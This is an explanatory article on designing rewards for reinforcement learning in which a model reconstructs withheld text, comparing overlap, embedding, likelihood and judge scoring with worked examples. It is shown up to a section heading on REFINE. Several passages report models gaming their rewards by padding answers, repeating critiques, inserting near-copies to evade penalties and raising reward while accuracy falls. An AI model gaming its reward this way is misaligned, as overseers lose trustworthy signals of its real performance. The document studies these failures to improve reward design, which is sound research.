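# How to score a model's reconstruction of withheld text: word overlap, embedding similarity, likelihood and model judges

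## What does it mean to score a reconstruction of withheld text?

Large language models learn mostly by predicting text. In pre-training, developers adjust a model to give a higher probability to each actual next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast collection of web pages, books and papers. A later stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes answers like the higher-graded ones more likely. This has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final number or run the code. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that many other tasks lack such a check, and that people must supply an answer or a test for every new problem.

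One way around the shortage is to hide a passage in an ordinary document and ask the model to reconstruct it from the rest. The hidden passage serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers. The difficulty is in scoring the reconstruction, which can be right even if its wording differs from the original, or wrong even if it uses many of the same words.

### From document to reward

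The person preparing the training data splits each document into a visible context and a withheld text. The model being trained, called the policy, receives the context and an instruction to fill the gap. It first writes a reasoning trace about what belongs there, then an attempt, which is its reconstruction of the missing passage. A scorer uses the withheld text as its standard and returns a number, the reward. Training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the reward.

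*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version built at Tencent. The researchers cut text into sentences, drop the very short ones and use each remaining sentence as a target. In one task the policy sees everything before the target, and in another it also sees the sentence that follows. They prompt the policy to reason step by step and put its prediction between two tags, so that a program can separate the prediction from the reasoning. A second language model then compares the prediction with the real continuation and returns 1 or 0. The policy makes eight predictions for each target.

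The length of the withheld text varies widely. Dong et al. (2025) ask the model to predict only the next token and give a reward of 1 when the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, withhold the next chapter of a novel, which can be 5,000 words long.

A developer could instead use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the policy directly to predict the withheld passage, which requires no sampling or reward and takes far less compute. Li and colleagues argue that the extra compute is justified because a finished text leaves out much of the thinking behind it, and a policy rewarded for successful prediction can learn to supply some of that thinking.

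### Three attempts at one sentence

Suppose the policy cannot see this sentence from a news article: "The committee rejected the merger because it would raise prices." Here are three attempts to reconstruct it.

- Attempt A: "Fearing higher prices, regulators blocked the deal."
- Attempt B: "The committee approved the merger because it would lower prices."
- Attempt C: "The committee made a decision about the merger."

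The content of the withheld sentence is what a reader could learn from it and check, namely that a committee considered a merger and rejected it because of the expected effect on prices. A reward for content should rank attempt A at or near the top. Attempt A says "regulators" instead of "committee", but the two words refer to the same people if the article has already said that the committee regulates the industry.

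Attempt C should get a low score. Everything in it is true, but it doesn't tell the reader the outcome or the reason, and the visible context has probably already shown that a decision was coming. Attempt B gets the outcome and the price effect backwards. Pass/fail scoring will treat B and C the same. With graded scoring, there is good reason to rank B last, because B, unlike C, would misinform a reader.

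If B still earns a high reward, the policy has been rewarded for surface mimicry, which means matching the wording, style or topic of the withheld text without recovering its content. Attempt C can earn reward in the same way, though less obviously, by staying on topic without making any specific claims.

Whether mimicry counts as a fault depends on the purpose of the reconstruction. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) trains a policy to rebuild the ending of a passage to find out whether the passage was in the model's training data. The aim is word-for-word recovery, so a good paraphrase like A would be weak evidence.

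### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

A reward of 0.4 says little by itself. It could be excellent for an obscure gap and poor for an obvious one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simple remedy, group relative policy optimization (GRPO): have the policy answer the same prompt several times and compare each result with the group's average. The comparison produces an advantage for each attempt:

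advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. A cap limits each step, typically to a change of about 20% in a token's probability, according to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such training. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so the reasoning trace becomes more or less likely along with the attempt it led to.

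A closely related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to language models.

We can see both by scoring attempts A, B and C along with an off-topic attempt D, "The chair adjourned the hearing early." The scorer is deliberately crude and rewards each attempt with the share of the withheld sentence's ten words that appear in it. The rewards are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.245.

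| Attempt | Reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right meaning, other words) | 0.2 | −0.82 | −0.27 |
| B (near-copy, reversed) | 0.8 | +1.63 | +0.53 |
| C (vague) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D (off-topic) | 0.2 | −0.82 | −0.27 |

With this scorer, training makes the false sentence more likely and penalizes the correct paraphrase exactly as much as the irrelevant sentence. If the scorer instead passes only A, the GRPO advantages become +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. GRPO amplifies the scorer's ordering whether or not that ordering is correct.

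Each value in the RLOO column is the reward's difference from the group mean, multiplied by 4/3. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) derives the general factor, N/(N − 1) for a group of N, and *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that dividing RLOO's advantages by their standard deviation gives exactly GRPO's. The methods therefore differ in whether they divide by the standard deviation, which matters when the scorer is noisy. If the four rewards had been 0.395, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.395, GRPO would have returned the same advantages as in the table, while RLOO's largest would have shrunk to about 0.013. Under GRPO, noise in the second decimal place of the scores can affect the policy as strongly as a clear preference.

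If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as Verma notes, the group provides no training signal. This rules out exact match, the most obvious reward for a withheld sentence, because almost every attempt would score 0, as would the others in its group. Verma suggests a graded reward instead, so that a near miss scores higher than a wild guess, but he warns that a policy can game such a reward in more ways.

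### Why free-form targets are hard

Attempts A and B are invented, but the pattern is common in real language. *MahaParaphrase* (2025), a set of Marathi sentence pairs that native speakers checked by hand, groups its pairs by word overlap. Some paraphrases are in the low-overlap groups, and some pairs with different meanings share at least 80% of their words.

*PAWS* (2019) collected pairs of English sentences with nearly the same words and sometimes opposite meanings. BERT, a leading language model of the time, had been trained to spot paraphrases on pairs of questions from the website Quora, which included few pairs of this kind. With one exception, both BERT and a simple word-counting model labelled the paper's sample pairs as paraphrases, including those whose meanings clearly differed. A learned scorer can have the same weakness as a word-counting one if its training examples never require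 it to look past shared words.

Even if a score judged meaning perfectly, a problem would remain, because the context often permits several good continuations. The committee in the article might just as plausibly have postponed its decision, or approved the merger with conditions. *What Comes Next?* (2023) stresses how much people differ when they continue the same story or conversation. People disagree even over a single word, and Ilia (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, treats this disagreement as something a good language model should reproduce.

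Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured how often people correctly guess the next token of ordinary web text. Sixty participants made 18,530 guesses, seeing the right answer after each one. They were right 29% of the time, and the seven who practised for roughly five hours did no better. If guesses were independent, the chance of getting ten tokens in a row at that rate would be about one in 240,000, though this estimate is crude because easy tokens cluster. Even an excellent writer will almost never reproduce the real sentence, and will quite often miss its content too.

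A low reward may mean that an attempt was bad, or that it was good but differed from what the author wrote. Yang and colleagues make the same point about reference answers in general, since a single reference may cover only some of the acceptable answers. Comparing attempts within a group removes some of this unfairness because all of them are scored against the same text, but a sensible continuation can still lose to one that matches that text by luck. One can only hope that the luck averages out over many documents and the differences in skill remain.

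Designers can also narrow the range of reasonable answers. Showing the sentence after the gap, as Li and colleagues do in one of their tasks, rules out many continuations. Gurung and Lapata give the policy a synopsis of the withheld chapter averaging 7.4% of the chapter's length, along with character sheets and a summary of the story so far. A scorer can also be more lenient. Li and colleagues first required an attempt to mean exactly the same as the next sentence, but found this too rigid because the policy often covered several sentences at once. They now accept an attempt that matches the opening of the text that follows, regardless of the attempt's length.

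Another option is to avoid free-form writing. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) removes paragraphs from a long document, provides them in shuffled order, and has the policy match each one to its gap. The answer is a list of letters that a program can check, but the policy only has to place the missing content, not write it.

### Four rewards

There are four main ways to measure how close a free-form attempt is to the withheld text. An overlap reward counts the words or word sequences the two texts share. An embedding reward uses a model that maps related texts to nearby vectors, and measures how similar the two texts' vectors are. A likelihood reward is based on the probability the policy assigns to the withheld text after its reasoning trace. A semantic judge is a second language model that reads both texts and judges whether they mean the same thing.

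Overlap, embeddings and judges all score the model's attempt at the withheld text, while the likelihood reward scores the reasoning trace. The policy therefore never has to write an attempt, as Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) note in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. Once the trace is finished, one pass of the model over the withheld text gives the probabilities. The group then consists of several traces for the same gap. A trace that draws on the article's concerns about consumer costs and concludes that the committee will probably say no should make the withheld sentence more probable than a trace that predicts approval.

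This eases the problem of many good continuations, because the policy can earn reward by making the true text easier to predict, even if it would have written something else. Gurung and Lapata chose a reward of this kind partly because of the "sheer variety of possible story continuations". Their policy writes a plan for the chapter, and a frozen copy of the original model measures how much the plan helps it predict the real chapter. However, the likelihood is still computed on the exact wording of the withheld text, so this kind of reward does not necessarily reward content.

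### What it would mean for a reward to work

People who say a reward works may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the score agrees with human judgment on a fixed set of texts. To test it, researchers collect pairs of passages, ask people which pairs mean the same, and check whether the score ranks those pairs above the others. *PAWS* and *MahaParaphrase* provide material for such tests. The texts exist before anyone applies the score, and nobody wrote them to get a high score.

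The claim that the agreement survives training is stronger. A policy produces millions of new texts during training, and each update favours whatever scored well, so a scoring flaw that affects one pair in a thousand in a fixed collection can come to affect most of the policy's output. Verma, working on tasks such as mathematics and web search, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so the run would have looked successful from the reward alone. Testing the claim requires a separate measure of content that is not used in training, applied to the policy's attempts at intervals during the run. Yang and colleagues make a related distinction by evaluating the fidelity of the feedback separately from the capability of the policy.

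The usual motivation for this work is the claim that training on reconstruction helps with other tasks, such as answering questions, solving problems or writing well. That claim can fail even with a perfect scorer, because a model can be good at recovering what an author wrote without being good at useful work. In the experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, a language model with only 125 million parameters, tiny even at the time, predicted web text better than every human participant, but nobody would have chosen it over those people to write a report. Gurung and Lapata state as an assumption that making the real chapter more predictable will also make the generated chapters better, and then ask human readers to compare the chapters.

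## When is counting shared words good enough?

The overlap rewards that researchers use are less crude than the word count that ranked attempt B first. Some account for word order, some penalize padding, and some require an exact match. Most come from grading translations, summaries and quiz answers. They take almost no compute, return the same score every time, and need no second model.

### Five formulas and one sentence

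Exact match gives 1 if the attempt and the withheld text are identical and 0 otherwise. Prefix match gives 1 if the withheld text begins with the attempt, however short the attempt is. Both usually ignore trivial differences such as capitalization.

Word-level F1 combines two shares:

precision P = shared words ÷ words in the attempt

recall R = shared words ÷ words in the withheld text

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

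Attempt A ("Fearing higher prices, regulators blocked the deal") has seven words and shares "the" and "prices" with the ten-word original. Its precision is 2/7, its recall 2/10 and its F1 0.24. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts each distinct word only once, which changes the scores slightly but not the ranking.

ROUGE-L uses the same formula but replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. In attempt A, "prices" comes before "the", but in the original it comes last, so only one of the two words can count and the score drops to 0.12.

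BLEU looks at n-grams, which are runs of n words. For each n from 1 to 4, p_n is the share of the attempt's n-grams that also occur in the withheld text, and BLEU takes their geometric mean:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the attempt is at least as long as the withheld text. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the attempt and r the length of the withheld text. A repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the withheld text. Attempt B matches 8 of 10 words, 5 of 9 two-word runs, 3 of 8 three-word runs and 2 of 7 four-word runs, which gives it a BLEU score of 0.47. Attempts A and C share no three-word run with the withheld text, so they score zero, because BLEU multiplies the fractions together. Most implementations avoid this by smoothing the score, for instance by adding one to the top and bottom of each fraction.

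| Reward | A (right meaning, other words) | B (near-copy, reversed) | C (vague) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word F1 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| BLEU, smoothed | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Word F1, ROUGE-L and smoothed BLEU all rank B first, C second and A last, but a reward for content should rank them in the opposite order. Scoring word order hurts A further, because a paraphrase can put the reason before the outcome.

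### Matching a few tokens exactly

Dong and colleagues use the strictest of these rewards, on the shortest targets. A prediction must exactly match the start of the true continuation, byte by byte, and stop at the end of a token. Comparing bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, lets a correct prediction cover several tokens, and the rule about where it stops denies credit for a fragment of a token.

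They trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on competition mathematics, after using a small model to discard positions where the next token was easy to guess. Before training, the model got 3.3% of next tokens right on the easiest of three test sets when it reasoned first, against 41.6% when it predicted directly. Training raised the figure with reasoning to 45.1%. On the hardest set, the trained model reached 23.8%, against 20.4% for direct prediction by the original. Most of the improvement thus came from the model learning to do the task at all, and the net gain over direct prediction was three or four points. Rewards that checked only the first token, or gave partial credit for wrong tokens, did about as well.

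The same rule would fail on a paragraph, because exact matches would be too rare to learn from. Even if the policy got each token right 45% of the time, independently of the others, only about one in 370 groups of eight attempts would contain an exact copy of a ten-token phrase. Prefix matching also gives the full reward to very short attempts, such as the single word "The" for the committee sentence. This is harmless when the task is to predict one token, but on a paragraph the policy would learn to write one safe word and stop.

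*MMRPT* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to image captions. It hides a word or short phrase that a reader could supply only by looking at the picture, and gives a score of 1 for an exact match or a correct opening. Because the targets are so short, accepting a correct opening loses little. For whole sentences, Li and colleagues kept the prefix idea but used a model judge to do the matching.

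Word F1 is more forgiving, and developers often use it to train agents that search the web and return short answers. Wan and colleagues compared its scores with a strong model's verdicts on 1,176 answers. F1 gave 0.67 to the birth date "June 3, 1943" when the truth was 2 June 1943, and to "Laurel McGraw Wagner" when the truth was Lauren McGraw Wagner. It gave 0 to "56,000" when the reference answer was "56000", and to "Trojans" when it was "the Trojan side". One word often determines whether a three-word answer is correct, but F1 gives that word only a third of the weight. Their agent learned substantially more when a cheap model judge replaced F1 as the reward.

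### BLEU as a reward for whole answers

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) got good results using BLEU to train models to follow instructions, although researchers have long considered it unfit for judging open-ended writing. Early attempts to train on BLEU were unstable and produced poor text.

They began with 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' responses and vote for the better one. They had other language models write reference answers for each prompt, then checked how often users had preferred the response with the higher BLEU score. Agreement rose with the number of references and reached 74.2% with five. Always choosing the longer response agreed with users 65.1% of the time. A reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score responses) with 27 billion parameters agreed with users 75.6% or 77.6% of the time; the paper gives both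 figures.

The quality of the references mattered more than their number. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72%, while one from a tiny model gave 60.9%, worse than judging by length. Gemini 2.5 Pro, though a strong model, gave only 69.5%. Its references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams outweighed the useful ones. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where the same answer can be written in many ways.

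The training set was the 5,000 prompts, out of 50,000, on which the untrained model's responses had the lowest BLEU. GRPO used groups of eight, with BLEU against one reference as the only reward. Humans wrote just under half of the references in the pool, and language models wrote the rest. The comparison runs used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, random rewards, or SFT on the same references. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

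| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, a first round of SFT) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass over the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU comes close to the reward model, and scoring with it is up to 48 times faster. The random-reward runs show that the gain is not a side effect of the training procedure. In the last row, plain SFT on the same references, with as many training steps as GRPO, beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. Chang and colleagues caution that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, but their benchmarks give little reason to prefer sampling and scoring over imitating the references.

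Two annotators, both co-authors who had not seen the outputs before, compared 120 pairs of responses from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of the 7B model. One found the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward model's version in the other 47.5%. An automatic fact-checker found more support for the BLEU version's claims on two of three question sets, but it doesn't check whether those claims answer the question.

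When Chang and colleagues required the model to reason before answering, the average score fell from 45.3 to 38.6 in a smaller run on 1,000 prompts. Reasoning might also lower scores in reconstruction, where the policy normally reasons first, although filling a hard gap in a document may benefit more from reasoning than answering a typical chat request does.

A later test was less favourable. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) started from a Llama-3.1-8B model already tuned to follow instructions. Training with a BLEU reward lowered its average on five open-ended benchmarks from 40.9 to 39.4, whereas a reward model raised it to 44.3 and the paper's own reference-based reward raised it to 46.3. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. The untrained Qwen model sometimes produced junk, such as computer code and some Korean in response to a request for headlines.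 It is easy to tell junk from a sensible answer using word overlap, but harder to choose between two sensible answers.

### Why a passage from a document is a harder reference

A withheld passage, like a reference answer, is one text representing many acceptable ones, and it contains names, figures and formatting that a good attempt should reproduce. For example, one Chatbot Arena prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The response with a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion scored higher on BLEU, and it was correct.

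But the instruction largely determines what a good answer contains. Two good answers to the population question must share the figure, while two good continuations of a news article may share almost nothing. Low overlap on an instruction therefore often means that the model misunderstood the request, which is why training on low-scoring prompts worked so well. With a document, the gap may just have been hard to predict, so selecting the lowest-scoring gaps could be a mistake.

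The 74.2% also reflects which response users liked better, not how well a response recovered the content of a reference, which users never saw. A strong model's answer is an example of what people like, so resemblance to it is evidence of quality. A passage from a document may be dull or eccentric, but the policy still has to recover the passage's content.

Developers who write their own references can also control their length and number, whereas a document supplies one passage for each gap, at whatever length the author wrote it. Length and number matter in training as well as in the agreement test. In the runs on 1,000 prompts, the 7B model trained with Gemini's long references scored 34.6, barely above its starting point of 34.3.

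A developer could ask a model to paraphrase the withheld passage and use the paraphrases as extra references, since BLEU accepts a match with any of them. If the developer adds "Regulators blocked the deal, fearing higher prices" as a second reference alongside the committee sentence, attempt A's BLEU rises from 0 to 0.59, while B's stays at 0.47. That paraphrase is unusually close to A, so a typical one would help less. Longer passages are also harder to cover with paraphrases, because the number of ways to say something grows quickly with its length.

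### When the wording is the target

Word overlap is the natural choice for detecting training data, because matching wording is evidence that the model was trained on the text. A model could infer from the rest of the article that the committee would reject the merger, but it would be unlikely to produce "because it would raise prices" word for word unless the sentence was in its training data.

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* uses three rewards, each measuring how much of the withheld ending the attempt recovers:

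- Token-set similarity is the share of the ending's distinct tokens that occur in the attempt.
- The subsequence reward is the LCS divided by the length of the ending.
- N-gram coverage is the share of the ending's distinct n-grams that occur in the attempt, for every n from 3 up to the length of the LCS.

With words as tokens, attempt B scores 0.78, 0.80 and 0.18. The last score, n-gram coverage, is much lower because B's two changed words break up all the long runs of matching words. A reward this sensitive to small changes is useful for detecting memorization but measures similarity in meaning poorly.

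The researchers either average the three measures or use n-gram coverage alone. They count distinct n-grams so that repeating a phrase doesn't raise the score. If an attempt is shorter than 67% or longer than 150% of the ending's length, they multiply its score by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, so an attempt twice as long as the ending gets half the score.

The reward itself could also teach the policy an ending it had never seen. One safeguard is to compare each attempt with the true ending and seven endings from other texts, and base the reward on the best match. A policy that has memorised the true ending should drift towards it, while one that hasn't is less likely to favour it over the decoys.

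On competition mathematics problems, the method gave a text from the training data a higher score than an unseen one 85.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for sampling attempts from the model without further training. In a smaller comparison without decoys, training with overlap rewards reached 81.3%, with a model judge 78.8% and with an embedding reward 76.9%, against 74.8% with no training. That comparison used a single random seed, so the gaps between rewards are only suggestive. The judge's instructions also gave weight to sound mathematics and a correct final answer, neither of which shows that the model has seen the text.

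One reconstruction followed the original solution to a matrix problem almost line by line but arrived at 2010 instead of 4018. This is a success for detecting training data, although a teacher would mark the solution wrong.

### Cheap ways to earn overlap

A reward based on recall invites long attempts, since every extra word is another chance of a match. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports this in a model that names the emotions in a recording. Its scoring ignored synonyms, so the model lost nothing by listing many emotion words and stood to gain a match. The paper tests three penalties for an answer of a words against a reference of w words, all of which apply only when a is larger than w:

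1 ÷ (a − w + 1)

w ÷ a

log w ÷ log a

When a reconstruction has eight words and the withheld text has four, the three length penalties multiply the reward by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.67. The harshest would severely penalize even a useful extra clause in a long reconstruction.

Precision has the opposite flaw, because it rewards attempts that are too short. The one-word attempt "The" can have perfect precision, so BLEU needs a brevity penalty, which multiplies that attempt's score by about 0.0001 when the original sentence has ten words. The detection work avoids the problem by using recall and limiting length separately.

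F1 balances precision and recall but can still reward repetition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching human ones, as judged by another model. When rewarded for recall, the critique writer produced far too many critiques. When rewarded for F1, it eventually repeated the same critique over and over, and its reward for matching rose while its judgments got worse. The researchers then instructed the matching model to check for repeated arguments first.

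Counting each distinct n-gram only once, or capping its count at its frequency in the withheld text, stops exact repetition from inflating a score based on plain word counts. Near-repetition is harder to stop. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trains a model to write very long texts, penalized overlapping sentences and repeated n-grams, but the model sometimes avoided the penalties by inserting slightly altered copies of earlier passages.

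Copying from the visible context is a particular danger in reconstruction. Attempt C matches "committee", "merger" and "the" twice. The article has almost certainly used all of these words already, so C can score 0.44 without predicting anything. Zheng and colleagues guard against copying by hiding only the first occurrence of a repeated word and deleting every sentence after the one with the gap. With documents, this also removes the sentence after the gap, which would help the policy.

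A rising score during training does not show whether any of this is happening. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a speech model separately on each of five overlap measures: BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE. Training on a measure produced the best score on that measure, usually at the expense of the others. Training on BLEU gave the best average score, but because all five measures count overlap, even that average is a poor measure of meaning.

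Attempt B passes all of these checks. It is the right length, repeats nothing that the original doesn't repeat, and keeps the words in order, and the reversal makes only two words in ten mismatch. To rank B below A, a reward would have to treat "rejected" and "approved" as further apart than "rejected" and "blocked", but a count of shared words treats both pairs as mismatches.

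## Does embedding similarity reward meaning or only topic?

An embedding reward compares vectors instead of counting shared words, so "blocked the deal" can earn credit for "rejected the merger" even though the two phrases share no content words. This helps with the worst fault of overlap rewards, which is how they score attempt A. It helps much less with attempt B, because embedding models tend to place a sentence close to its negation.

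### From a sentence to a number

An encoder is a language model that turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It splits the text into tokens and gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "deal" gets one vector in an article about mergers and another in a story about card games. A sentence encoder then combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole passage, often by averaging them. Developers typically train it on pairs that belong together, such as a sentence and its translation, to bring the vectors in each pair closer together and move the vectors of unrelated sentences apart.

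The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the cosine is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. For u and (4, −3), which are at right angles, the cosine is 0.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, skip the averaging and compare the two texts token by token. Each token is paired with the most similar token in the other text:

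recall R = average, over the withheld text's tokens, of the highest cosine with any token in the attempt

precision P = average, over the attempt's tokens, of the highest cosine with any token in the withheld text

F1 then combines P and R as it does for shared words.

Suppose the withheld text is "prices rose", the attempt is "costs climbed sharply", and the cosines have these made-up values:

| | costs | climbed | sharply |
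|---|---|---|---|
| prices | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| rose | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Recall is (0.9 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.85, precision is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.73, and F1 is 0.79. Word F1 would be 0. On the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems, BERTScore agreed with human judgments better than existing measures did, and it was also more robust on the *PAWS* pairs. These tests used fixed sets of texts, so they don't show that BERTScore would remain reliable as a training reward.

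### Why a reversal can score well

Encoders learn about words largely from the contexts in which they occur. "Approved" and "rejected" both follow "the committee" and precede "the merger", so their vectors can end up close together. Averaging then dilutes the remaining difference, because attempt B keeps eight of the original ten words. Swapping two names changes the average even less. All the words are still there and an average ignores order, so the swap matters only through the effect of context on each token's vector. A wrong number appears in the same context as the right one, so their vectors can also be close.

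A change affects the embedding even less in a longer passage. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a 44-word sentence saying that funding "may be available" for Fulbright scholars. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96, while negating one of the two sentences gives 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose encoders fail a simple comparison designed to test whether they detect negation. Encoders detect some other changes more easily. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), negation accounted for 29% of the encoders' confusions, and replacing a word with a more general one accounted for about 9%.

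Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, attributes part of the problem to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. Frias measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. Typical reversals scored about 0.72 against the original, and full restatements about 0.06. With words as tokens, attempt B scores 0.64 and attempt A 0.14, which fits the pattern.

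Across nine encoder configurations and 20 sentences, the reversal moved the vector less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons. But when Frias compared reversals and restatements with similar word overlap, the reversals moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons. In this matched test, the two best encoders ranked a restatement above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The test had only ten pairs in each category, but it suggests that good encoders capture meaning and that differences in wording can outweigh it. A reconstruction reward can't control for wording, because the policy generates the text. It could therefore rank B above A even with an encoder that does well in the matched test.

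Frias also audited a working system that was supposed to flag any rewrite that changed an instruction. It flagged rewrites with a cosine below 0.60 and missed all 56 harmful changes, including "withhold the study drug" becoming "administer the study drug", which had a cosine of 0.96. The system did worse when "must" became "should" or when a quantity changed than it did on negation.

A policy that can't see the sentence should rarely produce near-copies like B. More often, the problem is that the visible context gives away the topic, so nearly every attempt in a group will be about the committee and the merger. The reward then has to separate attempts that differ mainly in what they claim, and encoders are weakest at detecting those differences. Attempt C also benefits, since it stays on topic and claims almost nothing.

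### Bunched scores and a threshold

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but in practice the scores fall in a narrow range. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues suspect that the geometry that encoders learn is the cause. To make BERTScore easier to read, they average it over a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then report (score − b) ÷ (1 − b), which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, use the same arithmetic in a training reward, with a threshold τ in place of the baseline. If s is the cosine between the attempt and the withheld text:

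reward = 0, if s ≤ τ

reward = (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), if s > τ

The threshold marks a minimal level of adequacy that the model reaches before reinforcement learning begins, so only better attempts earn anything.

With GRPO, stretching the scale does nothing by itself, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. Bunching is harmless if the small differences are real, but GRPO magnifies them even if they are encoder noise. Cutting off low scores does change the advantages, as this example with τ = 0.6 shows:

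| Cosine | Advantage from raw cosine | Shaped reward | Advantage from shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.42 | 0 | −0.86 |
| 0.58 | −0.34 | 0 | −0.86 |
| 0.64 | +0.47 | 0.10 | +0.12 |
| 0.70 | +1.28 | 0.25 | +1.59 |

The threshold erases the difference between the two weakest attempts and favours the best one more strongly. If all four fell below it, the group would provide no training signal.

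Rescaling the similarity reward matters again once a developer adds a second reward, because it changes how much similarity counts in the total. Zhang, Liu and colleagues add 1.5 times the similarity reward to a language check worth 0 or 1. If τ is 0.6, a cosine gap of 0.04 would contribute 0.06 without rescaling and 0.15 with it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, standardize each reward within the group before adding them up. A reward whose scores are close together then keeps its intended weight, but standardizing also amplifies its noise.

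### The Tibetan experiment

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in Tibetan–Chinese translation and Tibetan news headline writing. They first trained the model with SFT on 5,000 examples, then with GRPO on the remaining data, sampling eight outputs per prompt. A frozen encoder trained on matching Chinese and Tibetan sentences supplied the similarity scores. For comparison, they trained another copy on all the data with SFT alone.

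| Measure | Translation, SFT | Translation, GRPO | Headlines, SFT | Headlines, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU or ROUGE-L) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 preferred it | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Chinese reading test | 41.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

GRPO raised the model's embedding similarity from 0.56 after the short first round to 0.72 in translation, and from 0.58 to 0.64 in headlines. SFT scored higher on both tasks, even though the GRPO reward measured embedding similarity and SFT never used it.

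The GRPO model kept more of its Chinese reading ability after translation training than the SFT model, which the paper credits to the semantic reward. However, SFT made three passes over the data while GRPO made one, and SFT's learning rate was 40 times as high. These training differences could explain at least part of the gap. GPT-5.2 clearly preferred the GRPO headlines, but it was given only the article and the two candidates, so its preference is evidence that the headlines were better but doesn't show that they were closer to the originals.

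In another comparison, on translation, embedding similarity reached 0.72 with the embedding reward and 0.64 with a BLEU reward, both with the language check. Adding BLEU to the embedding reward lowered similarity to 0.62. Measuring embedding similarity favors a model trained with an embedding reward, so these figures don't show that the translations were more accurate.

### REFINE compares hidden states

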